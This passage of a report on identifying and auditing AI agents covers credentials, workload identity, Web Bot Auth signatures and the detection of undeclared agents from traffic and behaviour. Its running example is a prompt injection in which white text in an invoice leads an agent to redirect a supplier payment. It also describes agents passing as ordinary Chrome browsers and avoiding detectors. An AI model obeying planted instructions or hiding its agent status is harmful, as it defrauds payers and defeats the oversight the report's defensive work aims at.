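The credential can also list the agent's limits for the service to check. In one of their examples, an agent that can read only text signs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary login. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the credential had listed this limit, the portal could have requested a human review. The accounting company could likewise refuse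 changes to bank details from any agent whose credential covers only addresses and phone numbers.

*AICID* (2026), a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, gives each system a lasting identifier and a public profile that lists its base model, version and linked human operator. This suits authorship, where readers want to connect papers over years, but the identifier doesn't distinguish one run of a system from another.

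### Workload identities and agent directories

Companies already have ways to identify software that runs without a person at the keyboard, such as the service that calculates tax for a web shop. A running piece of software like this is called a workload. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SPIFFE, a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities, as one way to identify agents. SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks facts about a workload, such as the machine it runs on and the system account it uses, before issuing a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a password where the agent could leak it.

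A SPIFFE name usually describes a role, such as "invoice agent, production", and several copies of the program can share it, though a company can give each run its own name. The name doesn't identify the model or the employee who set the task. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is extending workload identity to requests that pass through several systems, as requests from an agent with tools and sub-agents usually do.

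Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft announced in May 2025, gives agents their own entries in a company's Entra directory, alongside those for staff. The company creates individual agent identities from a blueprint, which is a template for a kind of agent. It can also name a sponsor, a person responsible for the agent. Administrators can find an agent, limit what it can access and disable it, much as they would an employee's account.

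The sponsor and the principal may be different people. One manager might sponsor an invoice agent that forty employees use, so the directory entry would identify the manager, not the employee who asked for the supplier change. The entry also persists from task to task. An investigator needs the token or log for that request to identify both the employee and the run.

| Scheme | What it mainly identifies | The person |
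|---|---|---|
| OAuth "client_id" | Registered software | In "sub", if the token has a user |
| RFC 8693 "act" | Whatever actor the issuer chooses to name | In "sub" |
| IDs for AI systems | A running instance, with the deployer and model as possible attributes | Only for high stakes |
| Authenticated delegation | An agent, down to the instance if the issuer includes it | Required |
| AICID | A lasting AI contributor and its base model | The operator |
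| SPIFFE | Running software, usually by role | Not included |
| Entra Agent ID | An agent that the deployer has registered | The sponsor; the user needs a separate record |

None of these mainly identifies the developer, though several could list the developer as an attribute. Treating the developer as secondary is probably right for most investigations, because the deployer knows which agents it runs and can contact the developer itself.

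### NIST's work in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on these questions through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, which builds example systems from commercial products. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or change with each task, how to connect it to a human's approval, and how to make agents log their "actions and intent" in a form that others can verify. Possible areas for the project included linking a user's identity to an agent, linking an agent's actions to its own identity, and tracking where the agent's data came from.

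The paper limited the project to agents inside an enterprise and postponed the problem of outside agents from untrusted sources. An employer could therefore use the results to manage its own invoice agent, but they would help the accounting company less, because it receives requests from the agents of many customers.

NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). A separate NIST request about agent security drew similar demands. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation among those that wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials with limited authority and very fast revocation. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines were the right foundation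 but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their support for agent identities is unsurprising.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the comments to criticise what companies were doing. People were sharing their passwords with agents, developers were giving agents API keys that never expired, and agents on employees' computers were running with the employees' full rights. The post called for each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. It described existing standards as a good starting point and consumer agents as a greater challenge, because a business has little control over an agent that its customer brings.

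NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series of posts in October. In November, NCCoE was still inviting comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has not yet published the practice guide it intends as the project's main result, which is to include a design tested in its laboratory.

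### Services and accounts with room for one name

In the original supplier case, the agent couldn't have used the token at all, because it worked through the employee's session cookie.

Sweeney, an engineer who is building a product for delegating credentials, raised this problem on an IETF mailing list in May 2026. An agent that shops for someone across many retailers will find that some sites accept only cookies, while others use API keys or their own tokens. At these sites, the delegation chain no longer names both the agent and the person. Sweeney asked the IETF, which was considering a design for auditing agents, to include a receipt that attaches to the content of each action and works whether or not the site uses OAuth. The agent's side could keep this receipt even if the retailer ignored it. Some agents also sign their web requests, which can at least show a site that an agent is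 using a cookie session.

As NIST points out, an API key also doesn't prove who is using it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A bearer token doesn't prove who is using it either, because it works for anyone who holds it. A thief who copied the token in the supplier example could change a bank account, and the log would name the invoice agent. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP, makes this harder by tying the token to a secret key that the sender must prove it has.

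A token can also fail to identify the agent when several agents share an account. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and for convenience a company may let its invoice, travel and help-desk agents all use the same one. The token would then name that account as the actor, so an auditor couldn't tell from the token which of the three agents acted. The company also couldn't cut off one agent's access without cutting off the other two.

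### Sub-agents and local models

An agent may start a sub-agent for twenty seconds of work. It is impossible to register each sub-agent in a directory by hand, so a developer may let sub-agents borrow the main agent's token. The log then shows their work as the main agent's. NIST advises that an agent's credentials should last only as long as the agent does. To achieve this, an authorisation server can issue each sub-agent a token that works for one service and expires within a minute.

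The record of who held the token has to last much longer. If the provider deletes its list of runs each night, no one will be able to look up "records-agent/run-8842" when the supplier complains several weeks later. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain accessible after its instance has stopped, and suggest the answer may depend on the field, as it does for financial records.

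When an employee runs an agent on a local model, no provider vouches for the claims in the agent's ID. The employee can download a model and connect it to their browser with a short program. They could then create a signing key and sign an ID for the agent. The signature would be valid, but it would show only that someone with the key had signed the ID. An employer can solve this on machines it manages by issuing the IDs itself. For private users, NIST mentions that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials that connect to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

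### A valid token for the wrong change

If the supplier change had gone through the API with the token shown above, every check would have passed and the money would still have gone to the author of the white text. The authorisation server would have issued the token for a task the employee had set, and the agent would have used it once, at the right service, within five minutes.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain the gap with two graphs in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. One traces who passed authority to whom, here from the employee to the agent. The other traces where information came from, here from the invoice to the account number. A token describes only the path of authority. They argue that a service should consult both graphs at each action and check whether the content behind a request should be allowed to prompt it. An invoice can reasonably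 supply an account number, but no field in the token covers whether white text addressed to AI systems can redirect a payment.

A narrower permission would help in some cases. With Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, the token could limit the change to supplier 2207, or to one particular new account number. If the token had contained a number that the accounts department had already confirmed by phone, the accounting application would have refused the false one. But if the agent filled in the request after reading the invoice, the token would contain the false number, and the employee would see a prompt to approve it.

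People get used to approval prompts. NIST compares them with the login notifications that attackers send repeatedly until a tired user accepts one, and warns that habitual approval undermines the accountability the prompts were supposed to provide. A log that shows an identified agent, a named employee and a recorded approval may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears. Enterprise Security Tech reports that government guidance on agents describes the same danger, in which a compromised agent with too many permissions approves payments or changes contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit log.

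### Authority or identity

Because of these failures, some specialists argue that services should give less weight to an agent's identity. Flanagan observes that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The accounting application could accept a signed statement that the buyer company permits this change to this supplier, even if the statement names neither the employee nor the agent. Surapani and colleagues make a related point, calling authentication "necessary but insufficient".

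There's also a privacy argument for leaving names out. Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to build trust in agents will let different services connect an agent's requests and assemble a picture of the person it acts for. A person's browsing might show that they visited several airlines, while their agent's requests could show that they wanted a flight suited to a medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview their employer didn't know about.

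The case for identifying an agent is strongest after something has gone wrong. Flanagan accepts that liability is perhaps the best reason to do so, since a court or insurer has to know which parties were involved and what authority each had. Developers also need IDs for recalls, and Chan and colleagues compare them with the serial numbers that let a manufacturer find faulty products. If one version of the invoice agent obeys instructions in white text, its developer can't use an anonymous permission to find the other companies that used that version.

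The accounting application and the investigator need different information at different times, so a credential doesn't have to show everything to both. RFC 8693 allows a token to identify the user by a pseudonym. The employer could use a different pseudonym at each service and keep the list that matches pseudonyms to people. The accounting company would then log "buyer employee 7K2" and run 8841, and a court or the employer's investigator could look up the name. The credential could show the software version openly, since the version usually reveals little about the user and is needed for a recall.

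This arrangement leaves the unpaid supplier dependent on the employer, which holds the list and may have reasons not to share it. It also fails if the employer deletes the list too soon. For ordinary purchases, these risks seem acceptable because the arrangement keeps shops from tracking people through their agents. For a change to a supplier's bank account, the employer and the accounting company already know the employee, so a pseudonym protects very little and the log should probably contain the real name.

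## How agents identify themselves to websites

A website that accepts only session cookies cannot use a token that names both the agent and the person, but it can still check each request for signs of which program sent it. Websites have used the User-Agent string and the network address for this for decades, and since 2025 some agents have also added a digital signature.

### User-Agent strings and published addresses

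A company that runs a bot, a program that visits websites automatically, can put the bot's name in the User-Agent string. OpenAI does this for OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. The string begins like Chrome's and then adds the bot's name, its version and a link to a page about it.

A program can set this text freely, so anyone's program can pass as OAI-SearchBot. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) add that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source engine behind Chrome, may have to look like an ordinary browser even if its operator wants the site to know that it is an agent.

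Many companies therefore also publish the ranges of IP addresses that their bots use. A site can compare a visitor's address with the list, or look up the address's host name. A careful site then checks that the host name resolves to the same address. When the software developer Simon Willison received a request that named the Russian search engine Yandex, a host name lookup returned a name ending in yandex.com.

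An address is harder to fake than a User-Agent string, but it identifies a machine's connection, not the company using it. Operators often rent machines from a cloud provider, which may later give the same address to another customer. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) notes that a bot loses its reputation when it moves to a new address, and that others sharing its address can damage that reputation. Operators can buy their own address ranges, but these are expensive. A published list of addresses also can't identify an agent such as Comet's, whose requests come from the customer's own address.

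An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each website. That works for a few partner sites but not for an agent that might visit any site.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove a link to a web address without any earlier arrangement with the site. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, it began as a proposal in May 2025 from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from February 2024 for signing parts of a web request. It works like this:

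1. The agent's operator creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
3. The agent signs chosen parts of each request and adds three headers. Signature contains the signature itself. Signature-Input lists the signed parts, the time limits and an identifier for the key. Signature-Agent gives the web address that leads to the public key.
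4. The site fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The site checks the signature. If it is valid, the site can log the address as the agent's identifier.

Sites identify the agent by its address rather than its key, so the operator can replace its keys and they will still recognise the agent. The address is unverified, though, until a site has fetched the key and checked the signature.

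The site also has to record which address each key came from. If it looked up keys by their identifiers alone, an attacker could sign with a key from their own domain while naming chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header. The site would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI without checking OpenAI's directory.

Smaller mistakes can make genuine signatures fail. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that built its own check for ChatGPT's signatures, lists several, such as assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish between verified, invalid and unverified requests, using "unverified" for cases such as an unreachable directory. An "invalid" entry in a log may be due to a software fault or an impostor.

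An IETF working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, which gives it more standing than an individual draft. The draft is not yet a standard, and its details may change. The group had planned to submit its specification for approval by April, but the draft had not reached that stage when the group adopted it.

### A signed request from ChatGPT

In August 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, to visit a test page on his website and recorded the signed request it sent (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*). The table explains the parts of the request that matter for identification. The rest were routine headers, such as the one listing the languages the browser accepts.

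| Part of the request | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET, /test-url-context | The agent asked to read one page |
| Host | simonwillison.net | The website, which the signing rules call the "authority" |
| User-Agent | Chrome 138 on a Mac | Not signed, and no mention of ChatGPT |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com, as a secure web address | Where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | @authority, @method, @path, signature-agent | The signature covers the website, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent header |
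| Signature-Input: created | 1754340838 | 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1754344438 | One hour later |
| Signature-Input: keyid | Begins "otMqcjr1" | A hash of the public key, used to select it from the directory |
| Signature-Input: nonce | Begins "_8jbGwfL" | A value meant for one use, so that a site can spot a copy |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |
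| Signature-Input: alg | ed25519 | The signing method |
| Signature | Begins "1AxfqHoc" | The signature, which the site checks with the public key |

Only the signature headers connected the request to ChatGPT. Anyone relying on the User-Agent string would have recorded an ordinary visitor with a Mac, though another header in the same request gave the system as Linux. The agent wasn't copying the string from Willison's browser, since he was using Firefox.

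The current draft requires agents to put a label before the address in Signature-Agent to match the address to a particular signature. Sites may still accept the older form that ChatGPT used here.

The request doesn't contain Willison's name, his instruction or an identifier for the agent's run. If OpenAI had kept the nonce or the exact time with its record of the conversation, it could probably have matched the request to that conversation, but the website could not do this alone.

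### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles a well-known company's, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. A key fetched from chatgpt.com shows that whoever controls that domain vouches for the key, but the site needs another source to establish that the domain belongs to OpenAI.

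The signature also doesn't show that an AI model chose the action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity. A person's actions can presumably carry the signature too, because when a user types a password for ChatGPT's cloud browser to submit, the login request comes from the same browser that sends the agent's signed requests.

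A signature mostly answers the second of the investigator's five questions, which program sent the request. It only narrows down the third, which agent instance sent it, because all users of a product usually share one identity. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a separate key, since websites could use it to track people.

*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "Hashed User ID" that Cloudflare has started to offer. It lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare argues that a site should be able to recognise users and hold them accountable when they act through an agent, as it could if they visited directly. An identifier like this would help an investigator separate one customer's requests from another's, but the agent's operator would still have to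 identify the customer. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take its ideas to standards bodies, but did not name the members.

Some agents rent a remote browser from another company, and a request can then carry two signatures. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent signs the request, and the remote browser adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Establishing that delegation chain would require delegated tokens or something similar.

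### Replay and the unsigned body

In a replay, someone copies a valid signature and uses it again. The possible damage depends on what the signature covers and when it expires. The draft requires an agent to sign either the website's name or the full address of the page. A signature that covers only the website's name and the Signature-Agent header works for any page, method and content at that site until it expires.

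Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether it has seen a nonce before. ChatGPT's signature lasted an hour, but it also covered the request's method and path, so someone who stole it could have used it only to read the same test page.

Encryption normally protects a request on its way to the site, but the site or its firewall provider may log the signature, and someone could copy it from the logs before it expires.

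The standard signed parts of a request do not include the body, which carries the contents of a form. Meunier and Major left it out because most automated requests only read pages and have no body, and because signing it would require an agent to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. To protect the body, an agent can hash it, send the hash in the Content-Digest header, and sign that header.

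This omission would matter if a cloud agent had made the supplier change. The new account number would be in the request body, so without a signed digest, the accounting company could prove that the agent's key signed a request to its website, but not that the request contained that number. Someone who had copied the signature and also had the employee's session cookie could send a different number under the agent's name.

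With a signed digest, the accounting company could keep the body and headers and later show that the key's holder had signed the number. It would also have to keep the public key, because operators remove old keys from their directories. A form for bank details is short, so a digest takes very little computation. Agents should probably add one whenever they change something.

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a site will accept it until the site's own copy of the directory expires. In the draft's example, sites can keep a copy for a day. Signatures made shortly after a theft are therefore weak evidence of who sent a request.

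The accounting company may not have the signature, because in most deployments, according to Rijo, a firewall or delivery service in front of the website checks it. If that service passes on only the result, the investigator has to get the original headers from it. A site can also check one signature and then issue a session credential for later requests, which leaves most of the agent's visit unsigned.

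### Which cloud agents sign

OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, as ChatGPT agent did before it. OpenAI lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel among the services that check these signatures automatically, which means the owners of many websites can recognise the browser without writing any code. The page with this list also says that the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments at launch, but OpenAI's user guide explains how to log in. An investigator would need to check what the browser could do on the date of a disputed change.

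Google signs its agents' requests less consistently. In March 2026 it introduced the name Google-Agent for agents hosted on its own infrastructure, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, added in May, says that only some of Google-Agent's requests carry a signature. An unsigned request therefore isn't necessarily a forgery, and Google advises sites to keep checking addresses, host names and User-Agent strings. It also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first and check the signature afterwards. This is reasonable when an agent requests a news article, but not when it requests a change to a bank account.

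Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that other companies use to run their agents, signs browser traffic with one key shared by all customers. A website can therefore recognise the service but not the company using it. Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers.

Meta appears to be the latest company to start signing its agent's requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection, noticed signatures on Muse's requests from around 12 October 2026. He saw relatively few signed requests and gave no count. Meta had announced nothing by the end of that month, and its public documentation still described only checks by IP address.

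### Agents in the user's own browser

None of this reliably covers browser agents that share a user's session. Auto browse runs in the user's local Chrome, so its requests presumably carry Chrome's normal User-Agent string rather than the name Google-Agent. If Gemini Spark moves a task from local Chrome to a remote browser, the task may appear to the website first as an ordinary Chrome user and then as Google-Agent.

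OpenAI's Atlas also looked like Chrome. Willison found that its User-Agent string at launch was identical to that of Chrome on a Mac. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found the same for Atlas and Comet. It also found that their client hints, a newer way for a browser to state its brand and version, named Google Chrome.

Atlas did identify itself in one kind of request. When its agent took control of a tab, the browser fetched the website's small icon in the background, and HUMAN Security found that this request named "ChatGPT Atlas". A website that kept records of these requests from before Atlas's planned shutdown in August 2026 may have accidental evidence that an agent was active.

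According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's store, and Perplexity refused to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. A better technical standard wouldn't remove the motive to avoid identification, because a signature also makes an agent easier to block.

An early version of the working group's charter, *DRAFT Charter*, covered "non-browser clients", which seemed to leave out an agent inside Chrome. The adopted charter, published on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers "automated clients", including AI agents that interact with websites for end users. It still excludes authenticating the end user, and it also excludes techniques for distinguishing bots that don't participate from clients that aren't bots. If a browser's maker chooses not to sign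 its agent's requests, the group will therefore not provide another way to recognise them, and the site has to detect the agent without its cooperation.

A browser maker that wanted to sign its agent's requests would also have to decide where to keep the secret key. If every copy of the browser held the same key, a user or thief could extract it and sign anything. The maker could keep the key on its own servers, but it would then have to process every signed request, which would slow the agent down and give the maker more information about what the user was doing. A separate key for each device would let websites track the device.

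The browser would also have to decide which requests to attribute to the agent. If Gemini opens a page and the employee then reads it for ten minutes, the page may keep sending requests on its own. The agent caused these requests by opening the page, but if the browser signed all of them as the agent's, the employee's reading would look like the agent's activity.

In the supplier case, the request that changed the account number had no signature. The accounting company shouldn't take this as evidence that the employee clicked Save. As Meunier and Major explain, a missing signature doesn't show that the sender is human, automated or trying to hide.

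### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has the best independent figures. It examined 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six explicitly used User-Agent strings like Chrome's together with home or local network addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though Google and Meta have since begun signing some of theirs. However, the index counts products, and one popular agent can produce more traffic than the other 29 together.

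Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, reported a much higher figure based on traffic. It said that 97.7% of the AI agent sessions it classed as legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, gives the figure but doesn't explain how Arkose decided which sessions came from agents. Arkose would have had to detect the undeclared agents itself, and any it missed would not be in the total. The 97.7% may also include agents that gave their names without proof. The finding that most agents don't identify themselves fits the index and DataDome's observation, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

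Even if every major company signed, the gap wouldn't close completely. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) stresses that all these schemes are voluntary and that a malicious operator can leave its agent unidentified. Whether the law requires an honest operator to disclose an agent is a separate question.

### The gatekeeper objection

Some participants in the IETF's discussions worry that if signatures let websites easily recognise approved bots, websites may start to refuse all others. Nottingham records the concern that every bot might then have to authenticate, which would favour large companies and make new bots harder to introduce. Websites could also refuse accessibility tools or agents that people want to use.

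Others think websites need more control, given how much bot traffic they now receive. Some bots belong to companies more powerful than the sites they visit, so a rule that weakens websites doesn't necessarily protect the weaker party. Nottingham found little objection to auditing what bots do, but considerable dispute about controlling their access. This is difficult to resolve because the same identifier serves both purposes. At its first meeting, the group had no clear view of the scope of its work, according to slides the IETF published afterwards.

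Under this design, any operator with a domain can publish a key, and any website can fetch it, without approval from a central authority. Meunier and Major add that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Under the adopted charter, the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". This is somewhat softer than the early draft, under which the design should not introduce new "choke points".

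This answer is convincing about the protocol but less so about how companies use it. Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. It also has a commercial interest in identification. On the day in July 2025 that it added signatures to its bot programme, it began a trial that lets websites charge crawlers for access. Browserbase, which provides remote browsers for agents and works with Cloudflare, compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Most websites could still treat a student's agent as unknown, even if it signs every request correctly.

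A strict policy would also mainly affect agents that identify themselves. Loosemore (2026) proposes "No signature, no entry" for requests from agents in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses. A website can't apply that rule to everyone who visits its ordinary pages, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. The rule would block an unsigned cloud agent that gave its name, but an agent in the user's own browser could still pass as the user.

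Loosemore accepts that some agents will be indistinguishable from customers, and therefore also recommends limits on consequential actions, such as a fresh confirmation before anything unusual. The accounting company, for example, could hold a change of bank details until someone had phoned the supplier on a number already on file. This would probably have exposed the false account whether the employee or an agent had typed it, without requiring any agent to register.

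## Recognising undeclared agents from their traffic and behaviour

When a request carries no signature and its User-Agent string matches Chrome's, a website can still look for signs of automation. Some signs come from how the visitor's software connects to the site, and others from how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Researchers call the combined pattern a fingerprint. In laboratory tests, they have used fingerprints to tell agents from people with almost no errors, but most of those tests were easier than the supplier case, in which the agent worked inside the employee's own browser.

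### Signals a site can observe

The first signal is in the encryption handshake, which sets up a secure connection. The visitor's software first sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a simple download script each send a different list. A method called JA4 turns the list into a short code, which the site can compare with codes it has seen before. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 distinct codes in traffic from people, scripts and agents. An agent that works through ordinary Chrome normally has one of Chrome's codes.

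The software then sends its settings for HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages. These include how much data it will accept at once and how it ranks its requests by importance. Each request also has headers, and the site can check their order and whether they contradict each other. For example, one header might name Microsoft Edge while another names headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window.

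Timing also helps identify agents, because an agent often sends nothing while its model chooses a step, then acts several times in quick succession. Once a page has loaded, a script on it can record the screen size, the number of processor cores, and every key press, scroll and mouse movement. Commercial services combine many of these signals. As *Proof-of-Agentness* describes, Cloudflare merges the results of several detection engines into a bot score, and its Precursor system tracks a visitor's interactions throughout a session.

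### The University of Massachusetts study

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested network and behavioural signals together on a website they had built. They ran six agent systems. Three were open source (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) and used the same OpenAI model, and the other three came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent went through the site 30 times. For comparison, 30 people went through it once each and three traditional web crawlers made 30 visits each, bringing the total to 300 sessions.

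The site had seven pages, which covered five scenarios:

1. Three pages each had a text field and a button. Two of them looked identical, but only one of those two buttons worked. The third page had a working button with an icon instead of a label.
2. A panel had to be scrolled to reach a button, which then revealed another passage.
3. A button appeared only when the mouse was over a panel.
4. The answer buttons in a quiz had hidden labels that didn't match their visible text.
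5. A button produced a confirmation message after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

The researchers trained an Extra Trees classifier, which combines the votes of 200 partly random decision trees. To validate it, they divided the data into 30 parts. In each round, they trained the classifier on 29 sessions of each type and tested it on the one held back, until they had tested it on every session.

The reported measures are accuracy, the share of sessions labelled correctly, and F1, which combines precision and recall. For an agent such as Claude, precision is the share of sessions labelled "Claude" that were Claude's, and recall is the share of Claude's sessions that the classifier found.

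F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.64. The figures below are macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each type of visitor.

| Signals used | Sessions compared | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 300 | 85.7% | 0.852 |
| Encryption handshake and HTTP/2 settings | 300 | 76.7% | 0.744 |
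| HTTP headers | 300 | 82.0% | 0.790 |
| Behaviour on the page | 210 | 100% | 1.000 |
| All of these | 210 | 100% | 1.000 |

The perfect scores cover only the six agents and the people. The crawlers didn't run the page's script, so they left no behaviour to compare, but their network signals alone identified them almost every time. The handshake and the headers were much less useful for telling the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents apart, and the classifier's F1 for Gemini was zero with either one. Request timing did much better, with an F1 of at least 0.90 for each of the three, and behaviour separated them perfectly.

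Kang and colleagues also tested how soon a site could classify a visitor. After three requests, the combined signals gave a macro F1 above 60%. Opening a single page often takes more than three requests, so a site could make a first guess before the visitor clicks anything. These guesses would be far better than chance, but too many would be wrong for a site to use them to block people.

Results would probably be worse elsewhere, partly because all 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, which protected their privacy but gave every human session the same hardware. As a partial check, the researchers removed the features most likely to identify a machine. F1 fell to 0.711 for the handshake and 0.741 for the headers but stayed perfect for behaviour.

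However, behaviour on this site may have been unusually easy to classify. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the fifth scenario in all 30 runs, while the people were asked to complete all seven pages. The behavioural features included activity on each page, so the classifier could have separated these four agents from people partly by one missing click. An accounting application has no such test page. The researchers also didn't test the classifier on agent versions it hadn't seen.

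One of the header findings is doubtful. Almost every page visit by every agent had its headers in a different order, which Kang and colleagues attribute to agents adapting to their task. But a model doesn't normally write the browser's headers, so the cause is more likely to be in the software, possibly in the logging. The comparison includes no matching count for people.

### Agents in the user's own browser

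In the Massachusetts study, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents all sent headers that named headless Chrome, which an employee's everyday browser wouldn't do. With a built-in agent, most network signals are the same whether the employee or the agent is acting.

Fayolle and colleagues tested this more directly, because their six agents included Claude's extension running in ordinary Chrome. From 1,370 visits, a classifier using only the handshake identified the type of visitor 45% of the time. Network addresses alone gave 60%, browser and device details gave 93%, and all the signals combined gave 99.3%. Cloud agents were easy to recognise from the network signals, but agents on the researchers' own machines were often confused with other local software. The human visits came from the same two Linux machines as the local agents. With so little variety, small differences between test set-ups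 may have been enough to identify a visitor. Identification would be much harder for a service with thousands of customers.

Behaviour is more promising. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents, including Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome, 1,000 times each and compared them with 56 students. On a Mac, Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints, but their behaviour differed. Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, while Claude normally filled a field in one step without any key presses. All seven agents moved the pointer straight to the place they clicked, whereas people left a continuous trail of movement. A classifier using only behaviour reached an F1 of 0.999.

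That figure fell to 0.80 for a forum, 0.74 for a shop and 0.63 for a flight booking when the classifier hadn't seen the task before. These scores also count an Atlas session labelled "Comet" as an error, so they don't show how often a person was mistaken for an agent. Adding browser details brought F1 back above 0.93, but the score would probably be lower for a built-in agent. The students used their own computers and the local agents ran on a few laboratory machines, so the classifier could partly recognise the machine. In the supplier case, the person and the agent used the same machine.

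Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. These blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, and the other six agents completed their tasks.

Undeclared agents are hard to recognise partly because many detectors have only two labels, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. Three of the detectors each labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added a third label for agents, their classifiers identified every agent session. However, the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out bots, while the agent did other tasks, so some of the difference between human and agent sessions may have come from the tasks.

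Choudhary and colleagues traced the signal to Playwright, the program that delivered Claude's clicks, and found no sign that it came from the model's reasoning. Developers also use Playwright for ordinary scripts without AI, so a detector of this kind gives evidence of automation, but a site needs other evidence to conclude that a model chose the action. The signal could also disappear after a routine software update. Fayolle and colleagues noticed several tools changing within four months.

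*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify the model behind an agent. It compared 14 models and recognised the easiest one with an F1 of 96%. The method assumes that the site already knows the visitor is an agent, and its performance fell almost to chance when the same models ran in different agent software, unless the classifier had been trained on both. An investigator couldn't use it to find a particular run, but a malicious website could use it to choose an attack suited to the model.

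### When the person and the agent take turns

In all of these experiments, each session was entirely the work of either a person or an agent. In the supplier case, though, the employee had been using the accounting application since the morning, and the agent worked on the supplier's page for perhaps two minutes. A classifier that gives the whole session one label would probably call it human, which would be correct for nearly everything in the session but wrong for the important action, the one the agent took on the supplier's page.

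The accounting company could divide the session into shorter stretches, but each would contain less behaviour to judge. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes. A built-in agent may also open one page, fill in one field and click once, which leaves very little to measure.

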